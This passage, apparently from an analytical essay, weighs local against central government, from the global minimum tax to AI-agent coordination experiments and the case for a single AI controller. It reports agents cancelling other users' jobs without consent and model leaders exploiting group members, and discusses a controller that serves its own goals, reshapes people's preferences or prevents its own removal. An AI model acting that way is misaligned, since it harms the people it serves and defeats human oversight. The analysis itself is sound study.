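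Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thinks the damage to investment is still to come. Michel applies other estimates of how taxes affect investment to the 1.7-point rise, and calculates that investment will eventually fall by about 8 percent. The exemption for staff and physical assets should soften the effect, but the exemption will shrink over time. Michel also notes that tax rates rose most for companies whose home country had an income inclusion rule, and concludes that countries could have taxed their own multinationals without a global agreement. The United States began doing so in 2017. But a country that acts alone puts its own companies at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to move their headquarters, which might have kept many governments from following.

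Havens have so far done better than Haufler and Kato's model predicts. In the model, a 15 percent minimum tax harms them, but Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a report that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving Guernsey because of its higher tax. Companies may be slow to move, however, so a haven that collects the top-up tax at once may lose the profits only after several years.

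### Competition by other means

The minimum tax limits only some of the ways governments can compete. Ireland still charges smaller companies 12.5 percent and Hungary 9 percent, and both add a top-up for large groups. Haufler and Kato's model predicts this split, because the minimum leaves havens free to compete for companies below the threshold.

Governments can also return part of the tax to large companies. Suppose a group earns €100 million, pays €15 million in tax and receives a €5 million research credit. If the credit counts as a tax cut, the group has paid only 10 percent and owes another €5 million. But the minimum tax rules treat certain credits that a government pays in cash as income, so the group has paid €15 million on €105 million, or 14.3 percent. It owes a top-up of only €0.75 million before any exemption and keeps most of the credit. Koch and colleagues report that Singapore,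 Ireland, Belgium and several others have introduced or redesigned credits to qualify. They conclude that the minimum tax will probably change the form of tax competition without ending it.

A common tax authority could close these gaps if it also controlled credits and subsidies. If it controlled only the tax rate, governments could still bid for companies with cheap land or lax pollution rules. The authority would not need to control local spending. It could charge one tax on capital everywhere, divide the revenue between jurisdictions, and let each decide how to use it and whether to add a tax on land. This would remove the incentive to undercut other jurisdictions' capital taxes and preserve much of the benefit of local choice, but it would also remove the restraint that Brennan and Buchanan valued.

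Dividing the revenue would still be difficult. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes UN negotiations on a convention that would give developing countries more say over how multinationals are taxed. According to the Tax Justice Network, the proposed text would tax these companies where they do business instead of where they report their profits. The network expects the European Union and Britain to gain the most revenue from this, but both oppose the text.

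## Experiments with AI agents and measurements of uniform behaviour

Experiments with AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone) allow a more direct comparison of one authority with many than field studies do. Researchers can give the same requests to one agent or to many, and repeat both versions enough times to average out random variation.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

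Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, made this comparison in 77 scenarios. In each one, several people with different goals share something too scarce to satisfy them all. There are four settings:

- Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.
- Programmers want their changes to a shared program tested and merged before a deadline, with only one or two machines to run the tests.
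- Urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is already full.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

A single current model can handle any one of these requests, so differences in the results should come from coordination. In one budget scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Once one agent spends a token, nobody else can use it, so every decision has a large spillover.

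The table gives results for two Anthropic models. For the budget and the deadline, the score is the value of the work completed as a share of the value achievable under the best possible plan. For the clinic, it is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a booking in time and the patient who lost a slot got a new one.

| Setting | Model | One agent for all | One agent each, with messages |
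|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Shared budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Release deadline | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

When the agents sharing a budget could not message each other, they reached only 7 percent of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured the particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

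### Why the teams did worse

Many of these agents took nothing from their team's shared budget, although economic models usually predict that people will take too much of a shared resource. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 percent to 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Large teams also used many of their tokens on jobs that never finished, which was even more strongly associated with low scores than inactivity was.

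Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A higher total score can therefore hide that some users lost their work without being asked.

A light form of central direction closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues kept a separate agent for each user but added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead beat teams without one at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, even if the lead could only advise, but teams of sixteen still did worse.

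For the release deadline, the teams did not even need a lead. They had merged changes in a poor order, putting the more valuable of two changes first in at most 49 percent of cases, compared with at least 97 percent for the single agent. Once the Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's priorities, they reached about 97 percent of the best possible value without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents did about as well when they were also told to drop the last change on the list.

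### Better rules for separate agents

The clinic gives the clearest evidence that separate agents can catch up. An agent has to move a routine appointment to see an urgent patient the same day, and the team agents often avoided this. Opus 5 agents booked most of the urgent patients they didn't see that day for a later one. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a waiting-list place, self-care advice or a referral to the emergency department.

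Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day without offering a substitute, to act on information from another caller, such as a relative, and to finish the booking before the call ends. The success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for the Opus 5 team and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for the Sonnet 5 team. Both teams now did better than the single agent, which had scored 84.3 percent with Opus 5 and 74.2 percent with Sonnet 5.

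Part of the original gap therefore came from missing rules, and closing that part did not require putting one agent in charge. But the researchers tested the added rules only on the teams, and the single agent might have improved too. They also wrote the rules after studying what had gone wrong, which is easier in a repeatable simulation than in a real clinic. And the rules suited every case, because nobody in the scenarios disputed that urgent patients should come first.

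In the group bookings, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked better than central control, where only one lead agent could place the order. Agents often ordered before seeing a message that was already waiting for them. Rerunning the failed Opus 5 cases unchanged satisfied the request 45.5 percent of the time. Central control barely raised this, to 47.4 percent, while the message check raised it to 73.1 percent.

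### What the single agent knew

The single agent received everyone's requests directly, an advantage that Oates thought central governments lack. In half of the clinic experiment's scenarios, each patient gives all the relevant facts in one call, and GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeds 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.8 percent for the single agent. In the other half, the facts arrive over two to five calls, often to different agents. The team's success rate falls to 56.9 percent, while the single agent, which receives every call, still succeeds 92.6 percent of the time.

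For at least one model, Opus 5, lack of information was only part of the problem. Its team scored 12 to 14 points lower than its single agent in both halves. In 80 percent of the cases the team missed when the facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still had no suitable booking.

The single agent could also treat users differently as easily as it could treat them alike. It therefore resembles a central government that tailors its policies to each place more than the one in Oates's theorem, which provides the same level of service everywhere. The experiment mostly measures what separate agents lose by failing to coordinate, and it provides little evidence about what people lose when a central government ignores their preferences. The users compete for tokens and appointments, but they do not disagree about what a school should teach or how much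 clean air is worth. They also cannot vote out a government or move to another town.

### Fifty identical drivers

Separate agents can also do badly because they are too similar. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads, round after round. All of them ran on the same small OpenAI model. If a share p of the drivers takes one road, the average travel time in minutes is

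60 + 160(p − ½)².

An even split takes 60 minutes, and putting everyone on one road takes 100. The agents received one of four daily messages.

| Daily message | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| No report | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 95 minutes |

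With the warning, about 96 percent of the agents crowded onto one road. In explaining their choices, they often mentioned other drivers switching, but almost none switched. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, any driver on the crowded road could have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The pattern lasted for 100 rounds in all ten runs.

Groups of 20 people playing the same game averaged 62 minutes with the warning. On a typical day, about half chose the recommended road. Some people usually took it, others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits throughout. Of 100 GPT agents, also in groups of 20, 98 took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time. The variety among people probably kept the roads balanced, though the experiment does not prove this.

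Oates's theorem leaves out a benefit of variety in how agents make decisions. The agents here all want a short trip, and deciding differently helps them get it. Ezaki and colleagues created some of this variety artificially by warning only 5 of 20 agents and giving the rest yesterday's travel times. The average trip took 65 minutes, less than if all the agents had received the warning or all had received the travel times.

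In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients would have borne nearly all the delay caused by the agents' similar behaviour.

The size of the effect varied by model. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model's agents settled permanently on one road. The original model did better when it could reason before answering, averaging 70 to 75 minutes. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default level of reasoning, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to try to outthink each other.

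### Capacity that nobody used

A useful message can cause crowding too. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents jobs to submit to two simulated servers. One server had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In the key test, nine agents have one last chance to submit a job. The recovered server can process six jobs and the other can process two, so if m agents choose the first and b choose the second, they complete

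min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Sending seven requests to the first server and two to the second would complete eight jobs. Sending all nine to the first completes only six, because the second stays idle.

The agents all saw the same record, which showed that the recovered server had just processed a job. With four of five models, nearly every agent chose that server, and the groups completed about six jobs. Groups running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed fewer than five. Each agent had reason to trust the record, but none could tell which of them should go elsewhere. Identical agents choosing independently complete the most jobs, 7.4 on average, when each picks the recovered server about 74 percent of the time.

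Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Overall, the agents chose each server about as often when they shared a number as when they had different ones. The improvement came from agents in the same group choosing different servers. Two other models hardly reacted to the numbers, so the method is not reliable.

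An authority that assigned each job to a server would have completed all eight, and independent decision-makers with varied habits might have come close by chance. Copies of one model that act separately have neither central assignment nor varied habits. But crowding is harmless when capacity is ample. With only six jobs left instead of nine, or one more round to submit them, the two models in that test completed everything they could have.

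### How alike today's models are

If people used agents built on many different models, their choices might vary enough to avoid such crowding, depending on how much the models differ. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and to pick any word. *Oak* made up 95 percent of the trees and *hammer* 95 percent of the tools. In 28 of the 96 tests, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. People's answers were more varied in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable data.

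Longer answers show a similar pattern across languages. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared 23 models with human volunteers in 13 languages, scoring pairs of answers to the same question for similarity in meaning. Two answers from the same model averaged 0.857, two from different models 0.750, and two from different people 0.657. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque.

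Such scores can exaggerate how similar two answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an influential 2025 study that treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of answers expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8 because they answered the same question. The models in the 2025 study passed that mark two to three times as often, which still suggested some convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the study had not established its main claim. Parikh's test avoids this problem by counting identical words, and Davey and colleagues include the human comparison that the 2025 study lacked.

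Models from different developers provide some variety. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured 18 models in 25 ways and found that they tend to make similar points in different words. Between 2024 and 2026, successive models became more consistent with themselves but not more like each other. In Davey and colleagues' data, too, switching to another model adds more variety than asking the same one again. A society that relied on several models would therefore probably get more varied answers than one that relied on a single model, but less varied answers than its own people would give.

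### Default values and local values

Agreement among AI models might be harmful when it concerns values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The participants chose among chatbot replies to everyday requests. The replies differed in whether they reflected traditional or secular values, or in whether they emphasized security or self-expression. For example, a grieving person might prefer religious comfort or secular advice.

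People within each country differed widely in their preferences. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, but only 41 percent of people's preferences did. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values.

The models could express other values when asked. In sets of four ordinary replies to the same request, at least one reply reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. The uniformity was therefore largely a default, which a developer or user can change more easily than a gap in the model's knowledge.

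Telling a model the user's nationality did little to change that default. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' answers to 101 questions with those of survey respondents in 13 countries, scoring the gap from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country reduced the average gap only from 0.343 to 0.336, while asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270. Prediction worked best for three of the four models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was hardly better than the other prompts.

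The gap cannot reach zero, because the models gave a single answer to questions that people answered in different ways. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the majority answer leaves a gap of 0.4. The models improved most on religion, gender roles and work. They still did poorly on trust in institutions and on democracy, topics that matter more for choosing how a government should act.

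### Predicting what people want

To tailor its policies, a centre needs to know what each place wants on average, but it often doesn't need to predict what each resident wants. This matters because language models predict individuals badly. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models imitate real adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. In the main Chilean test, the models matched the person's choice 51 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. On a smaller set of the Chilean choices, picking the more popular proposal was right 68 percent of the time.

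The simulated populations were also far too uniform. Their political preferences varied only 0.4 to 10.5 percent as much as those of the real people. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12 to 31 percent of the answers, so some apparent preferences came from the layout of the question. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports a similar narrowing outside politics. When models rated emotions on a six-point scale as if they were people from the United States, Mexico and Chile, they used the equivalent of about three points, while real people used about five.

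Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on surveys of American attitudes and of values in 63 countries. The models reproduced overall results reasonably well but exaggerated group differences two- to fourfold, and larger models did no better. In the United States, a person's politics explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in some models' answers it explained up to 67 percent.

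A centre that relied on such predictions could do worse than one that treated everyone alike. Suppose one town wants four police patrols a night and another wants six. A uniform centre sends five to each, so both are off by one. A centre that thinks the difference is twice as large sends three and seven, which gives the same errors. If it thinks the difference is four times as large, it sends one and nine, so both are off by three. If the loss grows with the square of the error, it is then nine times as large as under the uniform policy. The predictions concern survey answers rather than demand for police patrols, so this example only illustrates the risk, but tailoring helps only if the centre's estimate of the difference is less than twice the true one.

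A model can exaggerate or understate differences between countries depending on the prompt. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, used four fairly small models to simulate survey respondents. When the prompt gave only a country, divergence between countries was 184 to 501 percent of the human level. When the prompt added a detailed personality and life story, it fell to 14 to 59 percent. The lower figures may partly reflect how the researchers wrote the profiles, since they drew personal traits from the same list for every country.

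Giving a model more information about each person helps it imitate them only to a limited extent. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 19 studies that built "digital twins" from detailed data on real people. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper also cites a study of 74 countries in which models recovered most differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural differences.

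Training a model specifically for the task gives better results. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained six older models to predict which proposals Brazilians would choose from the programmes of two presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The models usually beat a simple rule based on each person's political orientation. For left-wing participants choosing proposals from Lula's programme, all six were right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the rule. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do. But this training requires records of real people's choices, so a centre would still have to ask at least some residents what they want.

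## What the trade-off implies for a single AI controller

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for a single authority over the whole world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would all be singletons, so a single AI controller is one too.

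### The case for a controller

A singleton could solve coordination problems that independent states may not be able to. Arms races are expensive even when they don't end in war, but a state that stops alone puts itself in danger. Competing powers might also waste the resources of space in a rush to claim them, or one state might use a technological lead to take from everyone else. These spillovers occur between the highest existing authorities, so no higher one can correct them.

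Bostrom also denies that a singleton has to be uniform, since it could contain many independent groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine might guarantee security and a few other basic conditions, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. It need not be rigid, unimaginative or inclined to micromanage, the way large human bureaucracies often are.

In the two-district model, such a controller would be the planner who tailors both parks and taxes and never does worse than local choice. If a controller were certain to behave this way, Oates's theorem would give no reason to keep local governments independent. But Bostrom claims only that some possible singletons would behave well, and warns that a bad one would ruin a whole civilization instead of a single state.

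### Which functions belong at the centre

*A conceptual framework for the identification and governance of European public goods* (Claeys and Steinbach, 2024) sorts government functions by spillovers, scale economies and how similar preferences are across countries. The paper considers what the European Union should do, but the same method works for a larger authority. The table applies it to eight functions. The ratings are rough judgements, and some differ from the paper's.

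| Function | Spillovers | Preference diversity | Where the main decision belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Worldwide | Moderate, mostly over pace and cost | Centre for emissions, local for adaptation |
| Epidemics | Large while a disease is spreading | Moderate | Centre for containment, local for ordinary care |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Potentially worldwide | Small over preventing attacks, large over who stays armed | Centre |
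| Taxes on mobile capital | Large | Large over how to spend the money | Centre for a common tax, local for spending |
| Schooling | Mostly small | Large | Local |
| Family law | Small, mostly when families move | Large | Local, with common rules for families who move |
| Language | Small, though a shared language helps trade | Large | Local |
| Worship | Small | Large, even within a town | The individual |

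The strongest argument for central control concerns weapons. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a possible future in which anyone with basic training in biology could kill millions of people. Everyone's protection would then depend on the least careful country. If each of 200 countries independently had a 1 percent chance a year of letting such an attack through, at least one would fail in 87 percent of years.

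The case for central control of epidemics is also strong, though less complete. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control* (2021) simulated a country with two states and ten counties. Giving the states and counties discretion lowered the total cost below that of a single nationwide policy only under a limited range of assumptions.

On climate, people in different countries agree more than their governments' policies suggest. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which covered 63 countries, found average support of 72 percent for various climate policies, with a clear majority in every country. But someone who supports a carbon tax may still object to its level or to paying more than people elsewhere. Claeys and Steinbach count climate protection among the functions on which European countries' preferences differ.

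People disagree more about family and religion, and these differences are not disappearing. *Worldwide divergence of values* found that countries had moved apart on 27 of 40 values in a long-running international survey. *Is Europe an Optimal Political Area?* (Alesina, Tabellini and Trebbi, 2017) found that attitudes to religion, gender roles and sexual morality also moved slightly apart between 16 western European countries from 1980 to 2009, even as their economies became more integrated.

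National governments may not suit these differences well either. Alesina and colleagues found that preferences and cultural traits varied about ten times as much within European countries as between them. If losses grow with the square of the mismatch, replacing a single European policy with one for each country would remove only about one-eleventh of the loss. For worship, the best policy is to let each person choose, so a controller that protected this choice would do better than a national government that enforced an official religion.

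The sorting also depends on what counts as a spillover. Suppose a million people practise an unpopular religion, and a ban would do each of them $10,000 of harm. If four billion others would each pay $5 to see it banned, a planner who added up everyone's preferences would ban it, because the $20 billion they would pay exceeds the $10 billion of harm. Under most liberal constitutions, such preferences don't count. Oates's theorem doesn't specify whether they should, so someone would have to decide before a controller began adding up welfare.

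People may also care about who decides. Claeys and Steinbach note that two countries might want the same defence spending but still want to control their own forces. A controller could give every town the school it would have chosen and still leave residents dissatisfied because they had no part in the choice.

### Whether the controller wants what people want

Oates assumed that both local and central governments serve their residents. An AI controller might not, because the people who run it use it for their own benefit or because it has goals that its developers did not intend. Developers can test a system before giving it power, but it may behave differently once nobody can stop it.

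In the two-district model, an example with invented numbers shows how much this matters, though it does not estimate how any real AI would behave. As before, residents put a weight of 0.1 on parks in one district and 0.3 in the other. Spillovers are at their maximum (κ = 0.5), which makes the case for the centre as strong as it can be. Total welfare is −1.120 under local choice and −1.001 under a faithful controller that supplies 0.2 to both districts, a gain of about 0.12.

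Now suppose the controller follows its own taste and spends only 2 percent of income on parks in each district. Total welfare is then

1.6 ln 0.98 + 0.4 ln 0.02 ≈ −1.597,

which is about 0.48 below local choice. If *q* is the probability that the controller is faithful, central control is better on average when

0.12*q* > 0.48(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.80.

So the controller needs about an 80 percent chance of being faithful, even for a service with the strongest possible spillovers. This figure depends heavily on the assumed taste.

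| Share of income the unfaithful controller spends on parks | Welfare compared with local choice | Chance of being faithful needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.74 | 86% |
| 2% | −0.48 | 80% |
| 5% | −0.16 | 57% |
| 10% | +0.03 | None |
| 30% | +0.07 | None |
| 40% | −0.06 | 35% |
| 60% | −0.55 | 82% |

A controller that spent anything from about 9 to 36 percent would beat local choice even if it ignored residents, because the councils do so badly when spillovers are this strong. A controller therefore doesn't need to share people's values exactly, as long as it is not far off. But because the model uses logarithms, the loss grows without limit as the supply of parks approaches zero. For something people cannot do without, even a small chance of a controller that provides none could outweigh any gain from coordination.

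Weaker spillovers make the requirement much stricter. With κ at 0.2, a faithful controller that tailored both parks and taxes would gain only about 0.02 over local choice. A controller would then need a 97 percent chance of being faithful, if an unfaithful one would again spend 2 percent.

Councils can fail too, which is the best objection to this case for decentralization. If each council also had a 10 percent chance of spending only 2 percent, the controller in the main example would need a 72 percent chance of being faithful instead of 80. If the councils were as likely to fail as the controller, central control would always be better on average. But separate councils rarely fail together. If their 10 percent chances are independent, both districts lose most of their parks only 1 percent of the time, whereas an unfaithful controller always fails both. When only one council fails, its residents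 can see from the other district's parks what they are missing.

### Preferences that the controller shapes

The theorem takes people's preferences as given, but a controller that taught children and answered everyone's questions could change them. If the controller that spends 2 percent on parks persuaded residents that 2 percent was right, it would then count as faithful, and the calculated loss of 0.48 would disappear even though park spending had not changed.

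A controller might do this without intending to deceive. Making people more alike also makes one policy easier to apply everywhere. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that a single optimizing system might deal with disagreements about values by forcing or nudging people to conform.

Human governments shape preferences too, through schools and public broadcasting, so this premise has never held completely. Education, news and opinion surveys should stay out of the controller's hands, so that people hear other views and someone else measures what they want. This is another reason to leave schools to local authorities. If countries' values had been diverging and suddenly converged, that would be a warning sign that the controller was shaping them, though people can also come to agree because the evidence has improved.

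### What the controller can know

Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, in *International Unions*, consider it unrealistic for a central authority to set a separate policy for each country, because information about countries' preferences is not public, or at least nobody can verify it. An AI controller might overcome the lack of information by learning exactly what a village wants, but the villagers would still have no easy way to check that its policy reflected what it had learned.

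Better communication weakens the case for local choice because it lets a centre use knowledge that once stayed local, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argued for firms. Where signals arrive late, a controller could still leave decisions to local branches that shared its goals. If technology also removed conflicts of interest between the centre and its branches, the main remaining advantage of independent governments would be that they try different policies.

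A controller could also run experiments, in some ways more efficiently than independent governments, which often repeat each other's failures because they don't hear about them. A controller could remember every failure, avoid duplicates and try many policies at once. Large companies usually struggle to experiment this way because a new project may threaten their main business and the project's managers gain little if it succeeds, but a controller need not have these conflicts.

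A single AI controller could miss good policies because it alone would decide which experiments were worth running. Suppose any authority wrongly dismisses one good policy in five. A single authority would then never try a fifth of all good policies. If five governments judge independently and copy each other's successes, all five would dismiss only about one good policy in 3,000. As a real example, Oates credited state experiments with making national trading in sulphur permits possible.

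A controller could imitate this independence by using several evaluators with different standards and running some experiments at random. It would have to let projects continue even when it believed they were mistakes, and its evaluators would have to judge projects differently. Identical agents in the traffic experiments often chose the same road, so copies of one model might not differ enough. A sufficiently capable controller may eventually explore better than separate governments do, but no experiment has tested this.

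### Whether authority can be divided or withdrawn

Oates's advice to assign each function to the right level of government assumes that the assignment lasts. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) argues that every federal system must keep the national government from overwhelming its members and the members from free-riding. The rules last only if officials at both levels have reason to obey them. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* adds that reducing one of these dangers makes the other worse. A single AI controller would be an extreme case of this trade-off, because it could end free-riding only by having enough power to overrule every local government.

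A mistake in the controller's design could also last a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways rapid growth might lead to a global government. One country or coalition might become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions to manage the change. Such a government would face no competing states, and AI could store and copy its values exactly, whereas the loyalty of human supporters may waver.

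The same technology might instead make a controller keep its promises. The controller's designers could build in a rule that its powers expire after ten years unless people renew them. In the parks example, suppose residents could recognize an unfaithful controller and return to local choice after a tenth of the time a faithful one would have served. The expected loss would fall by nine-tenths, and the controller would need only a 29 percent chance of being faithful, rather than 80 percent.

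This works only if the controller cannot prevent its own removal, so someone else must hold final power. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows this, since the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide the singleton's goals. The electorate would then be part of the highest authority, and the AI would carry out its decisions. Such a system would be much safer than an AI accountable to nobody, but it would need elections, courts and people able to switch the AI off even if it resisted.

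People also need a way to challenge individual decisions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* argues that a correct decision can still be illegitimate if nobody could contest it through a recognized procedure. A family that loses its home to a flood barrier may accept the decision if it had a fair hearing, but not if a machine simply calculated that the barrier was worthwhile.

### People who cannot leave

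People's ability to leave helps deter governments from ruling badly. Bostrom lists several protections that exist today and that a bad singleton would remove: people can emigrate from a failing state, other states may overtake it or intervene, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere.

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model how far the threat of leaving can protect people. A group of m members, including its leader, shares a fixed cost F equally in every round. By exploiting a member, the leader gains d in each of the L rounds before anyone can leave. The member then notices and leaves with probability α. When one member leaves, everyone else's share of the cost rises by

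F/(m − 1) − F/m = F / [m(m − 1)].

If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the leader has no reason to exploit anyone when

αδᴸF / [m(m − 1)] ≥ d(1 − δᴸ).

The left side falls quickly as the group grows. With F at 1, a leader of three people pays an extra 0.17 a round when one leaves, but a leader of 30 pays only 0.001 more. In the main example, where d is 0.4, δ is 0.99, L is 5 and exploited members always leave, the threat of leaving protects members only in groups of up to seven.

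The limit shrinks as people have to wait longer before they can leave, falling to three members for a wait of 20 rounds and two for a wait of 50. With a 50-round wait, no group can be both safe and worthwhile, because members also dislike giving up control and benefit from joining only in groups of at least three. Under a controller that governs everyone, nobody can leave, so α is zero in the model and the threat of leaving protects no one.

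Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran the game with 30 AI agents at a time, all using GPT-6 Luna. When a simulation began with one leader over everyone, leaders captured 104 percent of the gains from cooperation, which left their members worse off than if they had stayed alone. When all agents began on their own, leaders still took 92 percent. In both versions, groups repeatedly grew, lost exploited members and formed again, and two or more groups of three to seven members existed in 117 of 200 periods.

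The more capable GPT-6 Sol chose to exploit additional members in 42 percent of the situations that Luna's leaders had faced, compared with 32 percent for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its usual explanation was that new members would replace those who left. This shows that capable models can recognize when the threat of leaving is weak, but because the game rewarded leaders for exploitation, it does not show how an AI trained to serve people would govern.

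Other protections can work when individual departures do not protect members. Members might leave all at once, and audits or legal penalties could deter exploitation in a group of any size. A controller could also let people move between towns with very different rules. This would preserve much of the choice in Tiebout's model, including the choice of schools and taxes, but people would still live under the same controller.

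### A controller with a short list of duties

The sorting of functions suggests a compromise in which the controller handles only weapons, epidemics, emissions and perhaps taxes on capital. Adding unnecessary duties makes a controller harder to justify. Suppose the controller in the parks example also takes over a second service that is identical except that it has no spillovers. In that service, a faithful controller that treated both districts alike would make people slightly worse off, and an unfaithful one would do great harm. The required chance that the controller is faithful therefore rises from 80 to 95 percent. If a faithful controller instead tailored each service to each district, the required chance would rise from 78 to 90 percent.

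The model in *International Unions* supports fixing the list of centralized functions in advance. In the model, countries decide whether to join a union that sets common policies by majority vote. If the union hasn't committed to a list, the country with middling preferences wants to centralize everything, since common policies will match its tastes. Countries with other tastes expect this and stay out. If members first vote on which functions to centralize, and the union can keep to that list, it takes on fewer functions, attracts at least as many members, and produces a result that a majority of its members prefer.

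In the model, letting countries add to a common minimum leads the majority to vote for a lower one, because it can rely on the countries that want more to pay for the rest. The countries that want the most may therefore oppose being allowed to add more. A controller that chose the minimum by adding up everyone's welfare would not need to respond to such votes, but one that answered to an assembly might face the same problem.

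Lists of powers also tend to grow. Alesina, Angeloni and Schuknecht (2001), in *What Does the European Union Do?*, found that the scope and intensity of European policy-making had increased sharply over 30 years, with the largest recent growth in the areas furthest from the original mission of free trade within Europe and a common external trade policy. Member states had at least agreed to the treaties and could leave, as Britain later did. People under a single AI controller could neither withhold agreement nor leave unless its design let them.

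Even a short list of functions can imply wide powers. Limiting emissions would involve farms, homes and factories, and a controller able to find every secret biological laboratory could probably find every secret political meeting. Separate systems under different human authorities could handle weapons and emissions, so that capturing one would not give control of the other. Some functions may not need a controller. Most countries in the minimum tax agreement still set their own rates, AI-assisted bargaining might settle some local disputes, and in the budget experiment an agent that could only advise the others improved their results.

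### How many people should hold power

One AI system could answer to a single person or to everyone alive, so choosing a single controller does not determine how many people share power over it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, estimates the best number of powerholders for the long-term future at roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000. This estimate assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen people do.

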